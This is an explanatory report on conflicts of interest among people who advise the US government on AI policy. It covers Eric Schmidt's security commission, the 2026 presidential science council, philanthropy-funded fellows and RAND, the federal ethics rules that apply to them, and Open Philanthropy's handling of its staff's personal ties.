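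Winters lists some of Schmidt's investments. The most relevant is Rebellion Defense, which builds AI for the military and had won several government contracts. Schmidt was an early and substantial investor. He also held a stake in Abacus.AI and 20% of D.E. Shaw, a $60 billion hedge fund. The list can't replace the missing form, because it describes his investments in 2022. One entry, SandboxAQ, became a separate company only after the commission had closed.

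The commission at first refused to open its meetings or release its records, and EPIC sued in 2019. That December, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was a government agency and therefore subject to the Freedom of Information Act. The government then argued that an agency couldn't also be an advisory committee. McFadden rejected that argument in June 2020 and ruled that the commission also had to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which required it to open its meetings and records to the public. By then it had worked in private for more than a year, and it released its final report nine months later.

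The records EPIC obtained included a presentation by an outside group that framed American AI policy as direct competition with China. Another discussed using AI and psychology together to analyse video interviews and track behaviour. The rulings therefore gave the public some idea of who was trying to persuade the commissioners and how, but did not give it access to Schmidt's financial disclosure.

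The commission had a good deal of influence on legislation. It claimed on Twitter in September 2021 that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills--some already law". That was its own estimate, and "inspired" is vague, but Winters, a critic, agrees that many of its recommendations affected legislation almost immediately.

When the commission closed in 2021, its chair, Schmidt, its vice-chair, Robert Work, and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue its work. One of Schmidt's philanthropic funds pays for it. The project has published a post describing protective AI regulation as a product of "FOMO" (fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling". As a private group, it isn't covered by the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so it can choose its own members and meet in private.

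Schmidt's money also reached the White House science office. According to a Politico article that Winters summarizes, Schmidt's philanthropic initiative, Schmidt Futures, indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while he worked at the office. Aidinoff later became the office's chief of staff. The office's lawyers urged another employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. The disclosure rules for commission members would not have revealed either arrangement.

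### The president's science council in 2026

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) advises the White House on science policy. President Trump re-established it by executive order in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The council can have up to 24 members, and those from outside government serve without pay. The order gives the energy secretary most of the president's duties under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, insofar as the act may apply. It describes the outside members as "distinguished individuals and representatives", which leaves unclear whether they are legally special government employees or representative members.

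Trump appointed no outside members to the council for more than a year. In February 2026, a group of House Democrats sent a letter to its co-chairs, Sacks and Michael Kratsios, which Valerie Foushee's office published (2026). The lawmakers asked for a formal report on the council's membership and plans, according to FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel*. Trump named 13 members the following month.

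| Member | Main affiliation | Stake in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Sells AI chips |
| Lisa Su | AMD | Sells AI chips |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Develops AI models |
| Sergey Brin | Google | Develops AI models and sells computing power |
| Larry Ellison and Safra Catz | Oracle | Sells computing power to AI developers |
| Michael Dell | Dell Technologies | Sells servers for AI |
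| Marc Andreessen | Andreessen Horowitz | Invests in AI companies |
| David Friedberg | Venture capitalist | Invests in technology companies |
| Fred Ehrsam | Coinbase and a neurotechnology start-up | Founder and investor in technology companies |
| Jacob DeWitte | Oklo | Develops nuclear reactors that could power data centres |
| Bob Mumgaard | Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Develops fusion plants that could power data centres |
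| John Martinis | University of California, Santa Barbara | Works on quantum computing |

R&D World's *All 13 of Trump’s first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026) reports that all 13 have a financial stake in AI, but these stakes differ greatly. DeWitte may sell more electricity if AI grows, but a rule on testing models would affect him only remotely. Oracle has an agreement worth more than $300 billion over five years to provide OpenAI with computing infrastructure, so rules that slowed OpenAI down could cost Oracle a great deal. Oracle is also the only company with two seats.

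Andreessen's firm has at least 125 active AI investments, including one in OpenAI, according to the Revolving Door Project. In 2025 he also gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a political action committee that campaigns on AI policy. Friedberg hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks, one of the council's leaders.

PCAST also had industry members under President Biden. The minutes in its *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024) list Su, William Dally of Nvidia, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Phil Venables of Google. But companies used to be represented mostly by research heads and chief technology officers, as Taylor (2026) points out in *White House Announces PCAST Members*. In Trump's first term, university scientists held eight of the 15 seats and chief executives held two. Martinis is the only university scientist among the 13 members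 appointed in 2026.

Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said of the appointees, "What they lack in scientific credentials, they make up for in conflicts of interest," in a statement quoted by R&D World. Google, Meta and Nvidia had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration. At the time of the appointments, Google was defending itself in several federal competition cases and Meta faced regulatory proceedings.

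The council doesn't represent all of the AI industry either. Its members include executives from Nvidia and Meta but not from OpenAI or Anthropic. *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced systems, while Nvidia and Meta have argued against excessive regulation and did not back the slowdown. Trump could correct this imbalance when filling the roughly 11 places that were still open after the first appointments.

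No waiver for any of the 13 appears to be public, but that doesn't show that members have broken a rule. They may be representative members, they may have waivers that nobody has asked to see, or the council may not yet have discussed anything narrow enough to require a waiver. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing the members' legal status.

The council doesn't appear to have published any AI recommendations by mid-October 2026, although R&D World had reported that the first were due within 90 days of the appointments. On 15 October a White House task force on AI agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the council. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) says the report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Nvidia, Meta, Google and Oracle could all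 gain or lose from what the council writes about model control and accountability.

Sacks, the council's co-chair, is also an outside participant in the task force, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. He can therefore help decide what the task force asks the council, how the council answers and how the task force uses the answer.

### The Homeland Security board

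The Department of Homeland Security announced its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024. President Biden had told the department to create it under a law that lets the homeland security secretary exempt a committee from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The duties of balance and openness, which EPIC had forced on Schmidt's commission in court, were therefore optional for this board. Its 22 members included Huang, Su, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but also civil rights leaders and elected officials, so it was more balanced than the 2026 science council. In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, for the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure. It assigned voluntary responsibilities to AI developers, cloud companies and the government. The department ended the memberships of its advisory committees in January 2025, after Trump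 took office.

### Whether the advice favoured the companies

Executives have inside knowledge, such as how quickly a company could build a data centre or what a security rule would cost. They can also carry out some of what they recommend. If Huang agrees in a meeting that chips should have a security feature, Nvidia can start designing it, whereas a professor can only suggest it.

The case for appointing industry advisers for their knowledge is stronger for engineers than for chief executives. The chief executive of a company with tens of thousands of employees may know less about how its models fail than the head of its testing team. According to Scientific American, staff at a federally funded research institute largely prepare the science council's reports anyway. The council's report on AI risk will also cover the control of advanced models, but the two companies most outspoken about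 that problem have no seat on the council.

Company executives don't need a seat on a government commission to act on AI safety. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* describes a voluntary agreement on outside audits of AI systems that technology leaders signed with Trump in September 2026. A company can make such a promise without also helping to write the government's advice on whether a promise is enough.

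The security commission's recommendations give some support to the charge that companies advised in their own favour. In its final report, the commission called for raising federal spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, whereas Winters reports that the Biden administration requested $1.7 billion for civilian AI research and development for 2022. The commission also backed a national programme to give researchers access to computing power, which Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell. Winters objects that it made no specific recommendations to protect individuals from AI. This slightly overstates the case, because the final report proposed that intelligence and law enforcement agencies assess the effects of their AI systems on civil liberties, though those duties would have fallen on the agencies and not on companies selling AI.

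The commission did recommend tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment to China, which would cost the equipment makers sales. But none of its members came from a major chip or equipment maker, so the companies with executives on the commission gave up little. The recommendation shows that the commissioners were willing to put security ahead of other companies' profits, but not whether they would have put it ahead of their own companies' profits.

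None of this proves that the commissioners' interests caused the recommendations. Many people in Congress and the military who owned no shares in technology companies also wanted more AI spending and feared losing to China. A more varied commission might well have made the same main recommendations, perhaps with stricter conditions on how companies could use the money.

University scientists who advise the government also have interests at stake. In 2024, Biden's mostly academic science council unanimously approved a report on AI in research after nearly an hour of public discussion. According to FedScoop's *Scientists must be empowered — not replaced — by AI*, the report recommended more shared AI resources and better access to federal data, which would both help academics. It also recommended that funding agencies require researchers to submit plans for using AI responsibly, a burden that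 would fall on the council members' own profession. The security commission proposed nothing comparable for technology companies.

The same test will be difficult to apply to the 2026 council, because the White House's position already matches what several members want. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, NDTV reports, and officials told the Wall Street Journal that it would leave most risk management to industry. If the council recommends voluntary measures, it may be protecting its members' companies or agreeing with the president who chose them. A recommendation that the law require developers to report serious incidents or accept outside testing would be much stronger evidence of independence, since it would go against both the companies and the president.

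## Government advisers paid by AI safety philanthropies

Some of the people who advise the US government on AI are paid indirectly by foundations concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. A foundation gives money to a non-profit or think tank, which employs the adviser and lends her to a senator's office or a federal agency. Most of the disputes so far have concerned Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Critics see a conflict of interest because the foundation has views on policy and its main donor has owned shares in an AI company.

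### From the donor to the desk

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give money through their foundation, Good Ventures, and Open Philanthropy's staff choose the grants. In 2022 they set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places people with technical knowledge in government. Horizon pays the fellows' salaries, while staff in the government office where each fellow works, such as a Senate office, decide what the fellow does each day.

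Horizon's founders started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, according to Politico's October 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Mike Levine, a spokesman for the foundation, said it played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows even then. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the institute had become independent, but did not answer when Politico asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon says it has many donors.

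Philanthropic money also reaches government advisers through think tanks. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in 2019, and another $42 million in 2021. CSET's researchers testify to Congress and write reports, and some move into government.

### Who pays and who supervises

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow an employee from a state government, a university, a federally funded research centre or an eligible non-profit. The Office of Personnel Management's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* explains the procedure. The agency first certifies that the non-profit is eligible. This certification is permanent and can apply across the whole government. The employee must have held a career post at the non-profit for at least 90 days. The agency, the non-profit and the employee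 then sign an agreement that sets out the work, its length and who pays. An assignment can last up to two years and be extended by up to two more. The agency directs the work and may pay all, some or none of the cost.

It is normally a crime for a federal official to take a salary from a private source for government work. *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* (Cusick, 2006), a memo by the then director of the Office of Government Ethics, explains why staff borrowed under the act may do so. The act allows the organisation that sends them to pay them, and the Justice Department advised that the ban on outside salaries doesn't override this. Most other ethics rules still apply to them, including section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest statute that the White House waived for David Sacks.

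Borrowed staff must disclose their finances publicly only if they fill a post that normally requires it and are likely to serve more than 60 days in the year. Someone with a loosely defined project may have to file only a confidential form, or nothing at all. Agencies also don't have to send their agreements for these staff to the Office of Personnel Management, so it has no complete list of who is working where. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, complained about this in a July 2024 letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The foundation had asked for money to support 1,630 such posts without naming the organisations that would fill them.

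Fellowships in Congress work similarly. An outside group pays the fellow, and a member's office or a committee supervises her. Politico attributes this arrangement to the same 1970 act, though the Office of Personnel Management describes the act only as a programme for federal agencies. Different ethics rules apply in Congress, because section 208 and the regulation on impartiality cover only the executive branch, and the House and Senate write and enforce their own rules.

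### The Horizon fellows

Politico found that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led the Senate's work on AI legislation with the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. At least two fellows attended a closed Senate meeting with technology executives that September.

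The fellows' contributions are less clear. Open Philanthropy said on a web page that they would take part in "drafting legislation", but Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow had worked on the licensing plan. Young's office said its fellow did little on AI, and an aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and science. Politico established that the fellows had access to the people writing AI law, but not that any fellow wrote a particular provision.

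By November 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican congressional offices and six with Democratic ones, according to the Examiner. One fellow worked at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Horizon credits her in its profile with "supporting export controls" on chips. Another researched export controls at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. The Office of Personnel Management tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to staff they borrow under the 1970 act, but that guidance would not apply to a House committee or to a fellow who joined an agency another way.

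### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Section 4 of President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. Days before the signing, Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organisation RAND, told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action" due from the White House the following week.

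Cruz gave a fuller account in a September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Citing another Politico report, he wrote that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, had made to a Senate panel in September 2023, the month before Biden signed it. Cruz strongly opposed the order, though he and RAND agree that RAND helped with it. The overlap with Alstott's recommendations doesn't prove that Alstott wrote any of the order, since other experts were recommending similar measures.

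Open Philanthropy gave RAND three gifts totalling $26 million between April and October 2023. The first, of $5.5 million, was for Matheny to spend as he saw fit, and he put it into a training programme in technology policy and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Politico reported a second gift, of $10 million in May, for biosecurity research. In October, the month of the order, the foundation gave another $10.5 million, again for Matheny to allocate (Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*). Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesman, said that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing RAND's analysis.

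RAND's researchers weren't federal employees when they advised the White House from their own offices, so the conflict rules for officials didn't apply to them. They also didn't always publish their advice. In April 2023 Alstott sent a detailed licensing proposal to members of a philanthropic network and asked them to keep it off the public internet. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff. Hiday explained that the proposal wasn't final. People who didn't know about the proposal couldn't weigh it against RAND's funding.

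In September 2023 Matheny also became one of five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the AI company Anthropic. RAND said it had reviewed the appointment for conflicts and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". Even without a financial interest, he had a duty connected with Anthropic while his organisation was helping to draft rules for companies like it. That is a more direct institutional interest than a grant from a foundation whose donor owned some of Anthropic's shares.

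### How Ben Buchanan came to the White House

Matheny had founded CSET and served in senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. According to government records described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he used the 1970 act to hire Ben Buchanan, who ran a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

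The reimbursement weakens the claim that Open Philanthropy paid him to make policy, because taxpayers covered his salary while he was in the White House. He still had a professional interest in CSET, his former workplace, which got almost all its money from the foundation. He was also on leave from his professorship at Georgetown.

Buchanan helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic at about the time Buchanan entered government. In 2025, Anthropic urged the new administration to keep the export controls. The Examiner reports the view that this was a conflict of interest, but points out that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan said he "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

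### Why the criminal statute rarely covers a grant

A fellow on loan to the government from a non-profit remains the non-profit's employee, so under section 208 she must count its financial interests as her own. She doesn't have to count the interests of the foundation that funds the non-profit, or those of the foundation's donor.

The donor's wishes could matter under the statute only through their effect on the non-profit's finances, and that link is usually too weak to count. A rule on testing AI models wouldn't directly affect Horizon's finances. Open Philanthropy might give Horizon a larger grant if it liked the rule, but the statute doesn't cover effects this speculative. It could apply if Open Philanthropy had promised a bonus for getting the rule adopted.

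The statute does apply when government money might go to the employer itself. Cusick gives the example of a university employee on loan who supervises a federal research project and sees that it needs more work. She cannot recommend her own university for that work without a waiver. Some agencies have issued waivers to let staff on loan manage grants involving their home institutions, while others refuse because they doubt that these staff can set aside loyalty to their employers.

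An exemption lets professors on leave work on a rule that affects their university along with others of its kind, provided it has no special effect on their own. Buchanan would hardly have needed the exemption to work on chip export controls, since they had little to do with Georgetown's finances.

### The impartiality regulation

A separate regulation, 5 CFR 2635.502, deals with relationships that could make an official look biased even if she has no financial interest under section 208 (Office of Government Ethics, *Personal and business relationships*, 2025). It applies if a matter is likely to affect the finances of someone in her household, or if someone with whom she has a "covered relationship" is a party to the matter or represents one.

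A covered relationship exists with:

- anyone with whom she has or seeks a business or other financial relationship, apart from routine purchases
- members of her household and relatives to whom she is close
- anyone for whom her spouse, parent or child works or seeks to work
- any organisation she has worked for or helped to run within the last year
- any organisation in which she is an active participant, such as a club whose fundraising she leads.

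Paying dues or giving money doesn't by itself make someone an active participant. Seeking a job falls under separate rules.

The official then asks whether a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question her impartiality. If so, she must stay out of the matter unless an ethics official permits her to take part. He may permit it if the government's need for her outweighs the damage to public confidence, considering how sensitive the matter is, how much discretion she would have and how hard it would be to give the work to someone else. He must not consider her reputation for honesty. He has to put his permission in writing only if she asks.

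The list doesn't include friends, but an official with an unlisted concern can use the same process. In one of the regulation's examples, a defence official testing a jet engine would be justified in standing aside because his lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it.

The main limit is that the regulation covers only matters involving specific parties, such as a contract, a grant or an investigation. In another example, a Labor Department employee may keep helping to draft a safety law for all employers of five or more people, even though her husband works for a corporation that the law would cost money. Her supervisor can give the drafting to someone else to avoid a bad impression, but doesn't have to. CDC's *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties* confirms that general rulemaking also falls outside the regulation. Most disputes about AI advisers concern this sort of work.

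The regulation may have applied to Matheny when he hired Buchanan, because the agreement to borrow Buchanan was with a specific party, Georgetown. If Matheny had worked there within the previous year, he had a covered relationship with it and should have considered whether a reasonable person would question his part in the agreement. An ethics official could easily have justified letting him proceed, because few people had Buchanan's expertise. The permission need not be in writing, so the lack of a record wouldn't show that Matheny had failed to ask for it.

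A note at the end of the regulation says that nothing in it suggests employees should recuse themselves because of their "political, religious, or moral views". The regulation therefore does not require officials to avoid AI policy just because they believe AI could cause a catastrophe.

### One fellow, four assignments

Suppose a non-profit lends a fellow to the Commerce Department for a year. The non-profit gets most of its money from a foundation whose main donor owns shares in Company A, an AI developer. The fellow left a job at another developer, Company B, eight months ago and has sold all her shares in it.

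| Assignment | Section 208 | Impartiality regulation | May she take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reporting rule for all AI developers | No direct effect on her non-profit | No specific parties | Yes |
| Choose a firm to train staff, with her non-profit among the bidders | Her employer's interest counts | Permission under it cannot override section 208 | Only with a waiver |
| Assess a bid from Company A | The donor's shares don't count | No listed relationship | Yes, but she could ask an ethics official |
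| Assess a bid from Company B | She has no financial interest | Covered for one year after she left | Only with permission, for another four months |

She can work freely on the rule that applies to all developers, even though it could be worth far more to Company A than a single contract and is probably the assignment the foundation cares about most. If she moved to a senator's office, neither ethics rule would cover her.

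### Three claims that often run together

Critics often combine three claims that each need separate evidence: that a foundation funds the adviser, that its main donor owns AI shares, and that the adviser's views serve the companies concerned. In his letter to the National Science Foundation, Cruz wrote about Schmidt and Moskovitz paying for government staff and concluded that "large AI technology companies are influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside". In his letter to RAND, he called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company ran the foundation or provided its fortune.

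There is strong evidence that Open Philanthropy funds advisers, though the amount varies. It paid for Horizon's first fellows and provided almost all of CSET's funding. RAND also has other funders, including the federal government, which reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan. "Funded by Open Philanthropy" can therefore mean anything from a whole salary to a share of an employer's budget.

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and still held the stake himself when Politico wrote about Horizon and when Biden signed the order. He told Politico that any profit would go to his philanthropic work, and in 2025 he moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle. In 2017 the foundation recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years, and its director joined OpenAI's board to help oversee safety, as Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* explains. The grant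 gave the foundation no share of OpenAI's profits, but the board seat created an institutional interest. The marriages and friendships between the foundation's staff and Anthropic's leaders are separate from these financial and institutional ties.

The claim that these advisers' views serve AI companies has the weakest support. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic because only a few companies could cope with it. But in 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Moskovitz's shares were in Anthropic, so any advisers who favoured licensing to raise the value of his investment would have been backing a policy that one of the company's co-founders opposed.

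Export controls fit the claim better because Anthropic supports them, but so do many people with no tie to the company, including officials who worry about China's military. In the forum post *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's grantmaking on AI governance, lists chip export controls among the most concrete progress on worst-case AI risks. His post suggests that the foundation paid people who agreed with it about what would make AI safer, which is a simpler explanation than profit.

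### The case against the fellowships, and the replies

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. He also thinks they shouldn't draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. He described the Horizon fellows as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". This overstates the connection, since Horizon is a non-profit and most of its early money came from a foundation. But his rule doesn't depend on profit, because a foundation that spends millions to promote one view of AI risk has a policy interest even if its donor owns no shares.

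David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about secrecy. He thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide their links to Open Philanthropy and AI companies, and called for full disclosure.

Horizon replied that it has no control over the fellows' work. It doesn't take policy positions or direct fellows to particular offices, and the offices set the fellows' tasks. Heinrich's office and the House Science Committee both told Politico that their own staff supervise their fellows. Horizon also said it doesn't select applicants for their beliefs about AI risk, and some fellows have published essays against the most alarming predictions. But in a document from August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks",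 though it also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. A funder who can influence who gets a fellowship can affect the advice without supervising the work, so selection matters more than daily instructions.

Defenders also point to the shortage of experts in government. By April 2024 federal agencies had hired only 150 people into AI roles under Biden's order, as Cruz himself noted, and an office with no technical staff may have to rely on lobbyists. Zwetsloot said government should ideally have permanent experts and that he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would become unnecessary. The shortage is a good reason to accept fellows from outside, but it doesn't justify making the public search for their funders' names, because the government could publish those names without losing any expertise.

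Open Philanthropy published many of its grants, which makes some errors easy to correct. One grant to the Center for AI Safety, which organised a 2023 public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, has been misreported as $5.2 billion. It was $5,160,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. The larger sum would be about 15 times what the foundation committed to AI safety in all of 2025. The published grants are less useful for tracing money to individual advisers, because they list the organisation that received the money but not the senator whose fellow it paid. Levine would not tell Politico how much had gone to Horizon's fellows since the first grant.

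He also wrote that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and leave start-ups with less dangerous systems alone. Levine's reply works better for the reporting rules in Biden's order than for some forms of licensing. A reporting duty that applies only to very large models would impose costs on Anthropic but not on a small start-up. If every developer had to obtain a licence before building an advanced model, Anthropic would still face costs, but the start-up might be kept out of the market entirely.

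Raji's deeper worry was that a focus on distant catastrophes would distract Congress from bias, privacy and copyright, where new rules could cost AI companies money sooner. Hiday answered, correctly, that analysts can discuss both kinds of risk at once. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought Congress might legislate on AI only once before losing interest.

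### If a company paid instead

An AI company cannot lend staff under the 1970 act as Horizon can, because "other organisations" must show that they are non-profits. If an agency hired one of the company's employees as a temporary official by another route, section 208 would treat the company's interests as the employee's own. She would need a waiver or an exemption to draft a rule that directly affected the company, even if the rule applied to the whole industry.

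If the company instead donates to a non-profit that employs the fellow, Section 208 would cover the non-profit's interests but not the company's, just as it does not cover Open Philanthropy's. Coverage depends on who employs the adviser, so companies and foundations can both stay outside the law by giving through an intermediary.

A company usually has a stronger financial motive than a foundation, because a testing rule changes the company's costs as soon as it takes effect. But a foundation may care just as much about the outcome, and a fellow it pays may know just as well what it hopes for. Schmidt's case falls between the two, because he was a former head of Google who had AI investments and supported White House science staff through his philanthropy. Venkatasubramanian said Open Philanthropy was using "the same playbook".

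Levine and Zwetsloot pointed out that other groups, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund technology fellows in Congress. The practice is common, but it may still create conflicts of interest. Stretton's rule would apply to any of these fellows whose funder had a specific interest in the policy. For example, a fellow whose funder campaigns for larger research budgets could not work on those budgets.

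## Personal ties between a funder and the groups it funds

Foundation staff who choose whom to pay for advice on AI often have friends, partners and former colleagues in the same small field. The best-documented example is Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. Ethics laws for government officials don't cover a private foundation's staff, so Open Philanthropy wrote its own rules and decided how much to publish.

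### The OpenAI grant of 2017

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy published a page explaining why it had recommended $30 million for OpenAI and disclosing the personal ties between the two organisations. Dario Amodei, a researcher at OpenAI, was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. He lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement.

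The page disclosed that Karnofsky, the head of the foundation, was about to become the brother-in-law of someone at the organisation receiving the money, so readers could view the case for the grant more sceptically. But the disclosure did not reduce his influence over the partnership, since he took the board seat himself.

The 2017 page also went out of date. Both Amodeis later became vice-presidents of OpenAI, which made the family tie more important than when Dario was a researcher there. They then left to co-found Anthropic, in which Moskovitz invested.

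Some critics have asked whether stricter rules would have changed the foundation's decision, but this is hard to answer. Open Philanthropy wanted a say in how OpenAI handled safety, and might have paid for a board seat even if Karnofsky had known nobody there. But he might never have considered the grant without friends at OpenAI who could vouch for it.

### Why the disclosures stopped

In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI page appeared, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationships by default. It also removed most disclosures from its website, leaving a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand a grant. The foundation said that its view of what was important to share had changed, and that some disclosures "seemed to unnecessarily infringe on the privacy of our staff and grantees". It added that it might still publish a relationship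 if this would help other donors learn from its work.

The change made it harder to interpret a page that mentioned no relationships. Such a page had probably meant that there were none worth mentioning, but now the foundation might have found a relationship and dealt with it privately. One critic pointed out that if the foundation made another grant like the one to OpenAI, the public might never hear about the ties.

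The privacy concern is reasonable. A junior researcher who is dating a grantmaker has not chosen a job that invites scrutiny, as the grantmaker has, and a grant page can stay online long after a couple has separated. These points apply much less to the head of a foundation, whose engagement to a researcher's sister was relevant to a $30 million decision. Open Philanthropy could have published the ties of its senior staff and kept the others private. Instead it decided case by case whether the public needed to know, even though it was the organisation with the conflict.

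### What grant investigators must declare

The foundation continued to collect the information internally. In a public summary of its policy from August 2025, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that many of its staff had close personal ties to organisations that benefited from its grants. The strictest rules applied to grant investigators, the employees who assess applications and recommend which to fund. Each investigator had to list any of the following that might overlap with their grants:

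- family, romantic partners and close friends
- anyone who supported them financially
- previous employers
- professional mentors and people they had mentored
- financial and other interests that might create a conflict.

Investigators had to update the list at least once a year, and were supposed to add new conflicts as they arose. The foundation's legal team reviewed it, consulting the leadership and sometimes the investigator. The lawyers then drew up a shorter list of "material conflicts" and decided what to do about each. They could require the investigator to disclose the conflict to the grant's other approvers or to step aside, or they could bring in an independent reviewer. Whenever a new grant or a renewal came up, the investigator had to make sure their manager and the other approvers knew about the conflict.

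If an investigator's best friend ran a group that tests AI models, the lawyers might well keep her from working on that group's application. It is less clear whether they would let her assess competing groups' applications, even though rejecting those would leave more money for her friend's group.

The policy covered more relationships than the US regulation on impartiality, which lists neither friends nor mentors. But the lawyers who applied it worked for the foundation and consulted its leaders, an arrangement that is little help when a leader has the conflict, as in 2017. The lawyers also considered whether another suitable reviewer was available. This is sensible, but it made investigators with conflicts most likely to stay involved in specialised areas, where few others could check their judgement.

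The rules on money were narrower. Staff could not trade on confidential information or trade shares in companies on a restricted list, but the ban didn't stop them from keeping shares they already owned. The summary didn't mention the donors' investments, so the policy apparently did nothing about Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic.

Outsiders could read these rules but could not check how well they worked, because the foundation published neither the lists nor the number of investigators who had stepped aside.

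### Holden Karnofsky's account of his own conflict

Karnofsky has often discussed his conflict of interest in public. In 2023 he took leave from running the foundation to work directly on AI risk, starting with safety standards that companies might adopt voluntarily and governments might later enforce. When asked online how he would handle his wife's shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied that she had pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity, but that the pledge was not legally binding and did not cover her OpenAI equity.

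Karnofsky also said that he regularly opened meetings by disclosing the marriage if he wasn't sure the other person knew about it. This is better than a line on a website, which the listener may not have read, because the listener hears about the conflict just before the advice. But the disclosure reaches only the people in the meeting. A Senate aide who repeats Karnofsky's argument to a senator may leave out the marriage.

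Karnofsky expected that employees of AI companies would supply much of the advice on standards, and noted that their conflict was more direct than his. That is true of most employees, but few have as much money at stake as he does. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Daniela Amodei would have about 238 million shares after the company's stock market listing in November 2026, including some options and stock units that belong to Karnofsky. At the offer price of $83, the shares were worth almost $20 billion. If she gives away 80%, the couple will still have about $4 billion in Anthropic shares, and a 10% change in the price will raise or lower their wealth by about $400 million.

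In 2024 Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. He wrote that the foundation would benefit from "less ambiguity about my role in its funding decisions", especially given his marriage. The move did more to address the conflict than any of his disclosures, because his new job gave him no authority over grants. He may still have kept some informal influence with former colleagues.

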